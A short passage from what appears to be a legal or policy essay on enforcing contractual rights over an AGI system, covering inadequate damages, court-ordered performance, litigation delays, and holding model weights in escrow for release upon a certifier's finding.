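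Damages may also be too small to deter a breach. If a developer values sole control of an AGI system at $100 billion, it would rather pay a $1 billion judgment than give the system up. A drafter can state in the contract that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the holder may ask a court to order the developer to perform. That makes an order more likely, but a judge may still hesitate to supervise the transfer of a complicated technology between companies that no longer trust each other.

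The Auris case took almost seven years from the purchase to the final judgment. A court order that came seven years after AGI would be nearly useless, so it's better to draft the right in a way that lets its holder use it without going to court first. The Trust can do this because it elects directors by its own vote, so anyone who objects has to sue. A right to a technology is harder to arrange this way because the developer holds the technology. Software customers sometimes have an independent agent keep a copy of the supplier's code and release it if the supplier fails. An agent could hold a model's weights on similar terms and release them when the certifier makes its finding, but there would then be a second copy that thieves could try to steal.
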